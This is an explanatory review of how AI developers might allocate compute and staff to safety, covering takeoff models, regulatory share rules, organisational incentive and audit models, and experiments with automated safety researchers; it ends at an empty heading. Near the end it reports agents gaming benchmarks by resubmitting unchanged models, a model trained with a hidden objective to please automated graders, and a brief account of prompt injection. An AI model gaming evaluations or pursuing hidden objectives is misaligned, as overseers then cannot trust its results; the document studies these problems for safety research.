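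Gan compares these cases with Anthropic's accounts, in which at most 27% of compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more covers capability research, but also free users, internal use and safety work. Under the model, safety compute should come from capability research once that research's share exceeds 64%, and Anthropic's share could be below that.

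Evidence on demand also favours taking the compute from research. Economists have estimated that when the price of using language models falls by 1%, use rises by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. It would rise by 2% if customers valued services as the square root of their quantity. The estimates imply that extra services lose value quickly enough to put the threshold far above 100%. Gan notes that demand may respond more strongly over several years. Even so, the baseline result that the compute should come from customer services depends on an assumption about customers' preferences that the available data do not support.

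### Why safety compute comes early

Holding safety's share of compute at 14.8%, with the extra compute taken from serving customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A schedule that changes the share as capability rises lowers it to 51%, with the same loss to customers. This schedule gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start and returns its share to 5% when capability reaches the halfway mark. Letting the regulator cut capability research too would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point.

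Spending safety compute early works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces all the danger that follows. Diverting a given share of compute also takes less service away from customers at the start than it would a year later, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models.

"Early" here refers to capability more than to the calendar. Under Gan's equations, a full-speed lab takes about 15 of the 18 months to reach the halfway mark, because research is slow until models can help with it. Three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months. A simpler schedule that gives safety 25.8% of compute for roughly the first 12 months and 5% after that lowers the probability to 52.1%. The advice is therefore to keep safety's share of compute high for most of the 18 months and finish the work before the most dangerous stretch.

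This advice depends on a questionable baseline assumption that stronger models make capability research ten times as productive by the end of the period but don't make safety research any more productive. Gan shows that safety productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold before it could be better to raise safety compute relative to customers' compute over time. A tenfold rise, as for capability research, would exceed that threshold, although the best timing would still depend on how fast the remaining danger shrinks. Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. If a growing stock of chips made each share more useful for safety, one reason to spend early would disappear.

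### Scenarios, not estimates

The fall from 75% to 51% is what would happen under a set of invented conditions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also supposed that careful regulation could lower the probability to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the period and sets the productivity of safety research to match, so the model assumes that safety research works well.

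The best schedule would leave a 58% chance of catastrophe if the pause lowered the probability only to 50%, and a 43% chance if the pause lowered it to 30%. When Gan starts from a full-speed probability of 25%, the schedule lowers it to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold stays the same because every hazard shrinks in proportion. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If the danger at the end of the period continues and fades only as safety knowledge grows, a constant safety share of 14.5% leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

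Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. Gan directed this work, checked all the output and takes responsibility for it. Other numerical methods gave the same answers, which is good evidence that the code solves the equations correctly but doesn't test whether the equations describe a real lab.

### Rules that fix a share

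A regulator might find it easier to require a fixed safety share than to enforce a schedule tied to capability. Gan reports that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project tentatively proposes that, once AI can automate coding, labs devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. For now, the group recommends a trial with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

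The one-third figure is a share of research compute, while the 25% figure is a share of all compute. In Gan's baseline, safety and capability research together use 55% of the lab's compute, so a third of that would be about 18% of all compute. The AI Futures Project's 25% would be at least 83% of research compute, because so little compute is left for capability research.

Both rules would take compute mainly from capability research. A lab that met the one-third rule without enlarging its research budget would cut capability research from 50% of compute to about 37%, which would lower the pace to 86% of full speed by Gan's equation. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, the equation gives a takeoff period of about 33 months, which is 15 months longer than at full speed and three months past Gan's deadline. But the group expects the safety research to produce capability gains worth another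 5% of compute, which would shorten the period to about 28 months and bring it within the deadline.

The AI Futures Project itself sees a serious flaw in constant shares. Most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still fairly weak, and the group would rather slow down late, when the danger is greater and more capable AI systems can help with alignment and governance. In Gan's calculations, by contrast, when cutting capability research is worthwhile, most of the cut comes at the start, because an early delay postpones every later danger and prolongs exposure only while state risk is low. The disagreement probably depends on whether safety researchers learn much more in a month with stronger models than in a month with weaker ones. The AI Futures Project assumes they do, while Gan assumes in the baseline that they learn the same amount.

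Two alternatives avoid a fixed share. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, for instance to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging each company. It concedes that such judgements are subjective and that companies would press the assessors for favourable ones. IFP, a think tank, proposes that if automated AI research passed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff from the risky work to serving customers or to safety research. Such a trigger diverts no resources while the danger is low, but someone has to measure the danger and choose the threshold in advance.

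### When safety work also advances capability

A regulator that fixes a share has to do so before it knows how well safety research works. Gan tests how much worse the regulator does without this knowledge by having it choose one constant allocation for 13 versions of the model. In some versions, safety research is less productive than expected or its lessons carry over poorly to stronger AI models.

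In the ten versions without capability spillover, the chosen allocation keeps the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of its level under the best constant allocation for that version. Costs to customers are the same in all ten, and the ranking of the affordable allocations barely changes, so the regulator loses little by guessing. This is a weak test, however, because it compares the chosen allocation only with other constant ones. In the baseline, a schedule that changes with capability does 6.7 points better than the best constant share.

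If safety research has spillovers, meaning that it also advances capability, the loss from choosing in advance rises to as much as 5.9 points under the 11.5% limit on lost services. Gan supposes that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5% then speeds up capability research by nearly 2%, so better models reach customers sooner and make up for some of the lost services. A regulator that had known this could have required more safety research for the same net loss of services. In this exercise, finding out whether safety work has spillovers is worth more than finding out whether it is unusually unproductive.

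Spillover also makes a safety share hard to enforce. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and companies know much more about their own projects than a regulator does. For example, a better method of checking an AI agent's work may catch cheating, but it also gives the company a more accurate reward for training the next agent. The company could still count the whole project as safety work.

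To avoid this problem, the AI Futures Project would have auditors check whether the company publishes the work, without deciding what kind of work it is. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But requiring publication may make the safety research less useful, because a company will not want to run experiments on its best production code if it has to reveal that code. The group would therefore allow exceptions and start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability research. Alternatively, auditors could read unpublished work and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

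Labs would need better records for either approach. According to Gan, Anthropic told investors that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

### Early and late safety work

The lab in Gan's model can turn compute into safety knowledge from the first day, but real labs first need researchers, tools and a sense of which problems matter. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which predates both OpenAI and Anthropic, Toby Ord considered when to do this preparation.

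Ord's main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness": people see a danger more clearly as it gets closer, so later work is better targeted. A team that spent 2014 designing safeguards for the AI systems of 2026 would have had to guess how those systems would work. A lab now considering detailed safeguards for a type of model nobody has built faces the same problem, and would probably do better to study the models it has and leave the details until later.

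Four other considerations favour early work. The direction of a field or product is easier to set before people have committed to one. Self-improvement, such as learning skills or building better research tools, helps all later work. Growth compounds, because new researchers can train others. And some research has serial depth, meaning each step needs the result of the one before. Four six-month experiments that build on one another take two years, even if the lab could run a hundred at once.

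Investing in growth can produce far more safety work than starting research immediately, but only if there is enough time. Suppose ten researchers each train one new researcher a year, and the recruits do the same. After three years there are 80, who can do 80 researcher-years of safety work in the fourth year. If the original ten had done research from the start, they would have completed 40 by the end of that year. But if the danger arrives after two years, the group that trained recruits first will have done no safety research.

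Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on setting the course, improving themselves and building the field. That decade ended in 2024, so the same reasoning now supports giving more weight to direct research.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015) adds an argument for early work. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later. An additional researcher today therefore matters much more if the risk comes early, when few others will have done anything, than if it comes late, after a large total effort. This gives a lab reason to prepare for a short takeoff period even if its managers think a long one is more likely. Ord's *Broad Timelines* similarly argues for planning a portfolio of work across the range of possible dates.

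The case for starting early is stronger for staff than for compute. A researcher hired now will know more in a year, while a chip left idle today provides no extra compute later. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, a constant 5% share will provide four times as much compute in a year. A lab could therefore hire safety researchers, build its monitoring tools and begin slow sequences of experiments now, and postpone large experiments that need more compute or a stronger model. But if its managers expect automated coding within a year, new staff would have little time to learn the work, and moving experienced researchers from capability teams would be quicker.

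## Models of incentives and decision authority inside an organisation

The models above treat a developer as a single decision-maker. In a real company, a chief executive may decide that engineers should spend a fifth of their time on safety, but the engineers choose what to work on each day. The executive may also give a committee the power to stop a release, while the team that wants the release decides what to tell the committee about it.

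### Paying for measurable work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may work harder on basic skills but neglect what the test omits, such as creative thinking. An AI developer faces the same problem with an engineer who builds a product and also checks it for dangers. The company can see whether the product works, but not whether the engineer spent an extra day looking for a flaw that may not exist.

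In the model, people enjoy working up to a point, and until they reach it they don't mind how they divide their time. Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary will do ten units of work a week. If the manager asks for six units of product work and four of safety work, the engineer agrees. If total effort e exceeds ten units, the engineer bears a personal cost of (e − 10)²/2.

The company now offers a bonus of 2 for each unit of product work. Each further unit of effort costs the engineer about e − 10, so the engineer stops when e − 10 = 2, at twelve units, which is two more than before. The engineer drops safety work and spends all twelve units on product work, because each unit of safety work would mean giving up a bonus of 2.

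To compare the remedies, suppose a unit of product work is worth 3 to the company and each of the first four units of safety work is worth 5. The last column subtracts the engineer's cost of effort, which the company has to cover in pay.

| Pay | Product work | Safety work | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 6 | 4 | 38 |
| Bonus of 2 on product work | 12 | 0 | 34 |
| Bonus of 0.1 on product work | 10.1 | 0 | 30.3 |
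| Bonus of 2 on both | 8 | 4 | 42 |

Weakening the bonus makes things worse in this example. Even a bonus of 0.1 draws an engineer who is indifferent between the two tasks away from safety, and it produces almost no extra effort. The company has to remove the bonus entirely, and it loses two units of work by doing so. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed salary is best when the measured task is worth nothing without the unmeasured one. But many engineers care how they spend their time. An engineer who would give up 3 in pay to do a unit of safety work would keep doing it with a bonus of 2, so a weaker bonus can help with such people.

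The company does better with the fixed salary than with the bonus of 2 on product work only if each of those units of safety work is worth more than 4 to it. If most of the benefit of safety work goes to outsiders, a company may keep its bonuses even if it understands their effect.

Better measures would let the company reward both tasks equally. The engineer would then do twelve units and again accept whatever division the manager asked for. But measures cost money to develop, and noisy ones make pay depend partly on luck, for which employees want compensation. People can also game a measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students to improve her performance rating. A safety team paid a bonus for every flaw it found could similarly report hundreds of trivial ones and avoid a difficult investigation.

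The company could instead split the work between two engineers, one doing twelve units of product work with a bonus and the other doing ten units of safety work for a salary. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers should give one person the tasks that are easiest to measure and another person the rest, even if the two have identical abilities. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that they exaggerate how freely an employer can divide work. An engineer who writes training code makes many small choices about how carefully to test it, and a colleague cannot take over all of them. Explaining the code to that colleague is also unmeasured work, so a bonus for product work discourages it.

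Another remedy is to forbid competing activities. A company might bar safety researchers from taking product requests so that they don't drift towards work with more visible results, though it would lose some useful help with its products.

The model predicts that when a developer ties pay or promotion more closely to product launches, employees who do both product and safety work will do less unmeasured safety work. Employees who do only safety work should change much less. Research on job design in other industries gives the underlying idea some support, though it does not concern safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople, whom it could pay a salary, or used independent agents.

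### A veto without information

Separate safety staff need some way to affect decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, show why the formal right to decide may not provide it. In their model, a subordinate investigates projects and recommends one to a superior, who has the right to choose. The superior can investigate too, but that takes time. If she learns nothing, choosing on her own risks picking a terrible project, so she accepts the recommendation as long as her interests overlap enough with the subordinate's. The subordinate then has the real authority.

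A safety committee that has a veto but no information of its own can't tell which releases to block. Suppose 2% of proposed releases are dangerous, and the committee values a safe release at 1 and a dangerous one at −20. Approving every release unseen is worth 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 per release on average, while blocking every release is worth 0. The committee therefore approves everything, including the dangerous releases it would have blocked if it had recognised them. If it valued a dangerous release at −60, approving unseen would be worth −0.22, and the committee would block every release until it saw evidence that the release was safe.

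Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that a committee can use its veto to demand evidence even when it would otherwise approve. A team with good test results wants to show them, so withholding them gives the committee reason to suspect a problem. This works only with "hard" information, which the committee can verify, such as the results of a test its own staff can rerun. A team's assurance that it tested carefully does not qualify.

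Urgency also weakens a superior's control. Suppose a committee has about a 10% chance of learning which decision is best in each week of investigation, and approving without knowing is worth 80% as much, on average, as making the best decision. If the product will sell for 52 weeks, Aghion and Tirole's formula, ignoring interest, implies that the committee should investigate for up to 12 weeks before approving it. If a successor will replace the product after 16 weeks, the committee should approve it at once. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, or about 16 weeks. A committee that feared a catastrophe would investigate for longer, because approving without knowing would be worth far less to it.

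If two committees have the same formal powers, the one with its own evaluators, fewer cases and more time should block or change more projects. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that people censor themselves. If a committee never uses its veto, it may be powerless, or teams may be dropping risky plans because they expect a refusal. Researchers would therefore also need to count the projects that teams changed or withdrew before review.

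### When to stop

A well-informed committee still has to decide how much risk justifies a halt. If halting would prevent the disaster, it should halt when

probability of disaster × loss > cost of delay

Suppose a delay costs $500 million. Someone who counts $50 billion in potential losses should halt if the probability of those losses is above 1%, while someone who counts $5 trillion should halt if it is above 0.01%. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is $50 million for the first person and $5 billion for the second, so they will disagree about halting even if they accept the same evidence.

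These thresholds are too low if a delay removes only part of the danger; if it halves the probability of a disaster, both double. A person who counts outsiders' losses from a disaster should also count what outsiders lose by waiting, such as the benefit customers would get from a useful product. If that raised the cost of delay to $2 billion, the threshold for a $5 trillion loss would be 0.04%.

The committee will usually have to act on imperfect tests. Suppose one release in 1,000 would cause a disaster, and a test raises an alarm for 95% of dangerous releases and 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, the probability of disaster is only 0.94%, because safe releases are much more common. The person with the 1% threshold should therefore ignore the alarm, while the person with the 0.01% threshold should halt the release. Halting after every alarm delays about 106 releases for each disaster prevented,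 at a total cost of $53 billion.

If better testing cut false alarms from 10% to 5%, the probability after an alarm would rise to 1.9%, and both people would halt. A company can therefore settle some disputes about stopping by improving its tests, even if people still disagree about whose losses count.

If companies follow this rule, the same warning should lead to fewer halts when delay is more expensive, such as just before a competitor's launch. It should lead to more halts when the decision-maker answers to people outside the company who would bear the losses.

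### The case against a broad veto

A team that managers blame for disasters but not for delays has reason to block almost every project. A broad veto can also discourage other teams from looking for good projects. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put less effort into finding projects when they expect their superior to overrule them.

A committee that is informed half the time and often interferes with a research team's choice of project can do worse than one that leaves the choice to the team. Suppose the team's chance of finding its preferred project falls by one percentage point for each percentage-point rise in the committee's chance of being informed. The committee values its own favourite project at 100 and the team's favourite at 80 on average. If the committee is never informed, it accepts the team's choice and gets 80. If it is informed half the time, it averages 70, because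 the team finds a project in only half the cases. If it is informed 90% of the time, it averages 91, before subtracting the cost of investigating.

The team may also withhold what it knows. In the model, it volunteers information only if it expects to gain more from the committee's choice than from the chance of getting its own way. A safety committee that can veto any research that worries it could therefore end up knowing less about that research.

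These arguments apply to projects whose merits nobody knows at the start. Aghion and Tirole contrast them with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what is wrong and more checking improves behaviour. Skipping a required test before a release is closer to embezzlement, so a veto over such releases should do less to discourage good research. This favours a narrow veto with published conditions, though those conditions may not cover a danger that nobody foresaw.

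Another option is to let a team start work without approval and give the superior the right to stop it later, but make that right burdensome to use. The superior then intervenes only when the stakes are high, so the team keeps more of its initiative. This could suit an internal experiment that staff can shut down quickly, but it would not suit publishing a model's weights, because the company cannot recall the copies.

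### Embedded and separate safety teams

A safety engineer who works inside a product team can hear about a design change on the day it happens and suggest a fix before other code depends on it. But if the product manager sets the engineer's pay and workload, safety work competes with the launch for the engineer's time, as in the multitask model. A separate safety unit can protect its time for safety work and object without risking a product manager's displeasure. However, its members may learn about the change much later and may not know the code well enough to propose a workable alternative.

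In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), a review of corporate risk management, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI reports that critics have found that risk staff who are too close to profit-seeking colleagues may adopt those colleagues' attitude to risk. Risk staff may also not realise that they see only what those colleagues choose to show them.

An objection helps only if someone both notices the problem and presses the point. In an invented example, safety staff embedded in product teams notice 80% of serious problems but press only 30% of those against their manager's wishes, while separate staff notice 30% and press 80%. Each arrangement leads to a firm objection in 24% of cases. If staff worked inside product teams but a separate safety unit set their pay, they might notice 70% and press 70%, leading to a firm objection in 49% of cases. This shows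 why a company may gain more by improving whichever step a team does worse than by improving the one it already does well. However, employees in the mixed arrangement would have two bosses and might face conflicting orders.

Embedded staff would probably raise more concerns early and obtain many small changes. Separate staff would probably raise fewer concerns, and raise them later, but take more of them to senior executives. Counting concerns alone would therefore make the separate unit look less useful than it is.

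### Drift towards the safety limit

In all of these models, somebody makes a recognisable choice about safety. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that many disasters develop without such a choice. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation as working within three limits, set by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work.

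Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, while employees look for ways to do the job with less effort. People constantly try small variations in how they work and tend to keep those that save time or money. Because both pressures move the organisation away from financial failure and excessive workload, it drifts towards the limit of safe work.

Layers of protection can hide this drift. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past four independent checks that each miss 10% of such actions. One in 10,000 will get through. If pressure to save time gradually raises each miss rate to 50%, one in 16 will get through. Staff at any one check may see no consequences from its decline, because the other checks still catch most of what it misses. At an AI developer, one team might shorten a test, another might monitor a smaller sample of a model's actions, and a third might grant more exceptions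 to access rules, each relying on the other two.

Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Staff responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and operations had each made decisions that suited their own work, and together those decisions created the conditions for the accident. He argues against blaming the last person to make a mistake, because a different mistake would probably have caused a similar accident later.

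He considers three ways to resist the drift. A company can add a safety margin, but people tend to adapt and use it up. It can run safety campaigns, which work only while they continue to counter the pressure for efficiency. Or it can make the limits of safe work visible and let staff practise near them, which he prefers. An AI developer can make some limits visible, such as a minimum time for testing or a minimum share of activity to monitor, but it is much harder to show staff how close a new model is to escaping their control.

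Rasmussen also expected separate safety departments to become obsolete as regulators replaced detailed instructions with general objectives, because ordinary managers would then weigh safety in every decision. This is hard to reconcile with his account of drift, since those managers are under pressure to cut costs.

His model predicts that as commercial pressure grows, tests will get shorter and exceptions more common, even if nobody decides to lower safety standards. After an accident, investigators should find several weakened protections, not just one error. But accident reports alone are a poor test of this, because busy organisations that never had a disaster may have just as many weakened protections. A better test would track test length, exceptions and weakened protections over time at companies with and without accidents.

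### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Schuett proposes that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence", a common way to divide responsibility for risk in banks and other large companies. The people who build and sell products form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which helps and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks whether the whole arrangement works and reports directly to the board.

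In Schuett's model of an AI company, research and product managers would be responsible for the risks of their models, and a chief risk officer would lead the staff who challenge those managers. He advises against simply giving the job of challenging managers to existing technical safety teams, because they rarely see risk management as their job. He argues that clear roles would reveal risks that no one is managing, including those that two teams each assume the other is handling.

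The arrangement is popular, but evidence that it reduces risk is weak. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it helps organisations meet their risk objectives. Critics say that it adds bureaucracy and that sharing responsibility among several groups may leave none of them responsible. If the model is right, companies that adopt it should have fewer unmanaged risks. Researchers could check this by asking, for each serious risk, whether one named person is responsible and has the resources to act.

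*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes a more detailed case for the auditors. "Internal audit" here means a permanent function that is independent of senior management. It could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it gives real authority to a board that otherwise depends on executives for information. The auditors don't need a veto, because the board can replace the chief executive.

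Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units reported a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The study is small and measures perceived risk. Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, depends on the skill of individual auditors and can fall under the control of the executives it is supposed to check.

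Gomez and colleagues consider what such auditors should examine. An audit of a model's dangerous abilities provides the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. An audit of who can approve a release or override a warning is cheaper and stays valid for longer, but it cannot show whether the model is dangerous. Auditors who can read code and internal logs will find more, but giving them access increases the risk of leaks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage their most serious risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that such checks at AI developers covered company-wide governance.

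If internal audit works as Schuett hopes, boards should receive bad news that executives did not volunteer, and managers should fix the reported problems by agreed dates. If executives have captured the auditors, audit reports should contain few serious findings and leave out the projects that matter most to the company's revenue.

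## Experiments on what additional safety work achieves

The models above depend on how much risk an additional unit of safety work removes. Jones had to guess this amount, and Gan derived it from an invented scenario. Experiments can measure something close to it. Researchers take an AI model with a known failure, such as lying under pressure, apply some safety work and test how often the failure still occurs, usually with a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks). A better score is evidence of what safety work achieves only if the safety work caused the improvement.

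### Scores that rise without safety work

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond what models gain by becoming more capable. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

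| Safety property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass refusals | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". How closely a score tracks capability can also depend on the formula used to calculate it. For example, a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because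 it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

A property that improves with capability may still be important, but the next model will probably have more of it without extra safety spending. Extra spending is therefore likely to achieve more on problems such as sycophancy, which got worse as these models became more capable.

Later studies often find a weaker link between capability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and a measure of misalignment shrank from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40, although the second figure's margin of error included the first. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models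 in two families and found that size had opposite effects. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that such studies define safety differently and that most compare only a few sizes or mix model families.

Developers' choices seem to affect safety more than model size does. *aiXamine* (2026) found large differences in safety between models that shared a base but were trained differently afterwards. Safety work itself could therefore plausibly make models safer, but comparisons of finished models don't show how much work went into each one.

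### Automated safety researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came closer to measuring a marginal return by applying successive attempts at safety training to the same model. For each of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, five AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.

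Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. Scores were averaged over three to five benchmarks so that a method got zero unless it improved every benchmark. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic, with which Chen and Kirchner were affiliated, reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

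Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though one test run might have shown the researchers what to fix.

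In Anthropic's chart of the deception results, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the human proposal closed roughly 62% to 71% of the gap. Both used the same central idea, training the model to give the same answers with and without pressure. Much of the agents' advantage here may therefore have come from repeated testing.

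Each agent cost about $4 an hour in Claude usage fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and 150 training runs would take another 75 hours on one chip. One idea that took a human researcher eight hours cost $1,200. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who built the system and checked the benchmarks by hand.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared people with AI agents on a task where they could test their work. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days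 tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Two people working eight-hour days at $150 an hour would have cost $16,800, so the agents achieved much more for a similar sum. But the people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

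### How quickly returns diminish

Chen and colleagues also had 12 agents work for a week on each of two larger models, trying to reduce ten failures at once. Each agent had eight Nvidia H100 chips. A method's score rises with the number of failures it reduces and the size of the reductions. The table gives the best score so far among methods that passed every check, and the chip-hours available to the agents by then.

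| Time | Chip-hours | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 192 | 11.19 | 4.18 |
| 1 day | 2,304 | 17.13 | 20.19 |
| 3 days | 6,912 | 18.25 | 38.66 |
| 7 days | 16,128 | 21.61 | 38.66 |

On GLM-4-32B, the first 192 chip-hours added 11.2 points, while the last 9,216 added 3.4. The second and third days added about one point on that model but more than 18 on Qwen2.5-72B. The results after one day gave little basis for predicting this difference.

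Higher benchmark scores didn't always bring a matching improvement in a separate test, in which another AI tried to provoke failures in conversation with the small models and rated the results from 1 to 10 (lower is safer). The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method that ranked in the middle on the benchmark lowered this to 5.4, while the method with the highest benchmark score lowered it to 5.7. But Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures, too few to tell whether the gains stop or only slow down.

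How much additional safety work achieves also depends on how much usefulness a developer will sacrifice. On GLM-4-32B, the agents found a method that scored 48.02, more than twice the winner's score, but it failed the checks because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. In the main experiment, every winning method lowered the model's measured ability to follow instructions, and for five failures the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The capability check allowed this because it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said the methods preserved general capability, and the revision changed this claim to "largely preserves".

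### What this would mean for staff and compute

If these results held outside the test, a developer should give more compute to automated searches for fixes to well-understood failures. Its researchers should spend less time proposing and trying fixes themselves and more time deciding what to measure. When agents tried to improve results on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, they closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. Wen and colleagues also expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck.

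Cheap searches could increase the share of the budget that goes to staff. Suppose a researcher spends a month preparing benchmarks for one failure, at a cost of $24,000. A search on a small model might cost $1,200, so staff would account for about 95% of the total. A week-long search on a large model would cost about $56,000 if chips cost $3 an hour, and the staff share would fall to about 30%.

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether agents need guidance from experienced researchers. Wen and colleagues found that agents discovered better methods faster when each started from a different research direction. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 that did not, and the two groups performed about equally well.

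Chen and colleagues also tested agents on a model close to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic called this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, which must address far more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 also chose its method using the same kind of test that produced the final score, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

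Much alignment research has no benchmark score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents working on such problems could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving the company confident in a model that is not aligned. Even with benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Replacing staff with compute is therefore riskiest where the results are hardest for people to check.

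### What access buys

Developers can also use safety resources to look for problems nobody has identified. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated graders used in training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams who did not know this had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

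This suggests that a developer could get more from its auditors by giving them more access, without adding staff. But four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill, and the experiment can't separate the value of access to the weights from that of access to the training data. It also doesn't show how much a fourth day would have helped. Marks and colleagues knew there was something to find because they had planted the objective, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether the model is safe or the search was too short.

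### Tests that models recognise

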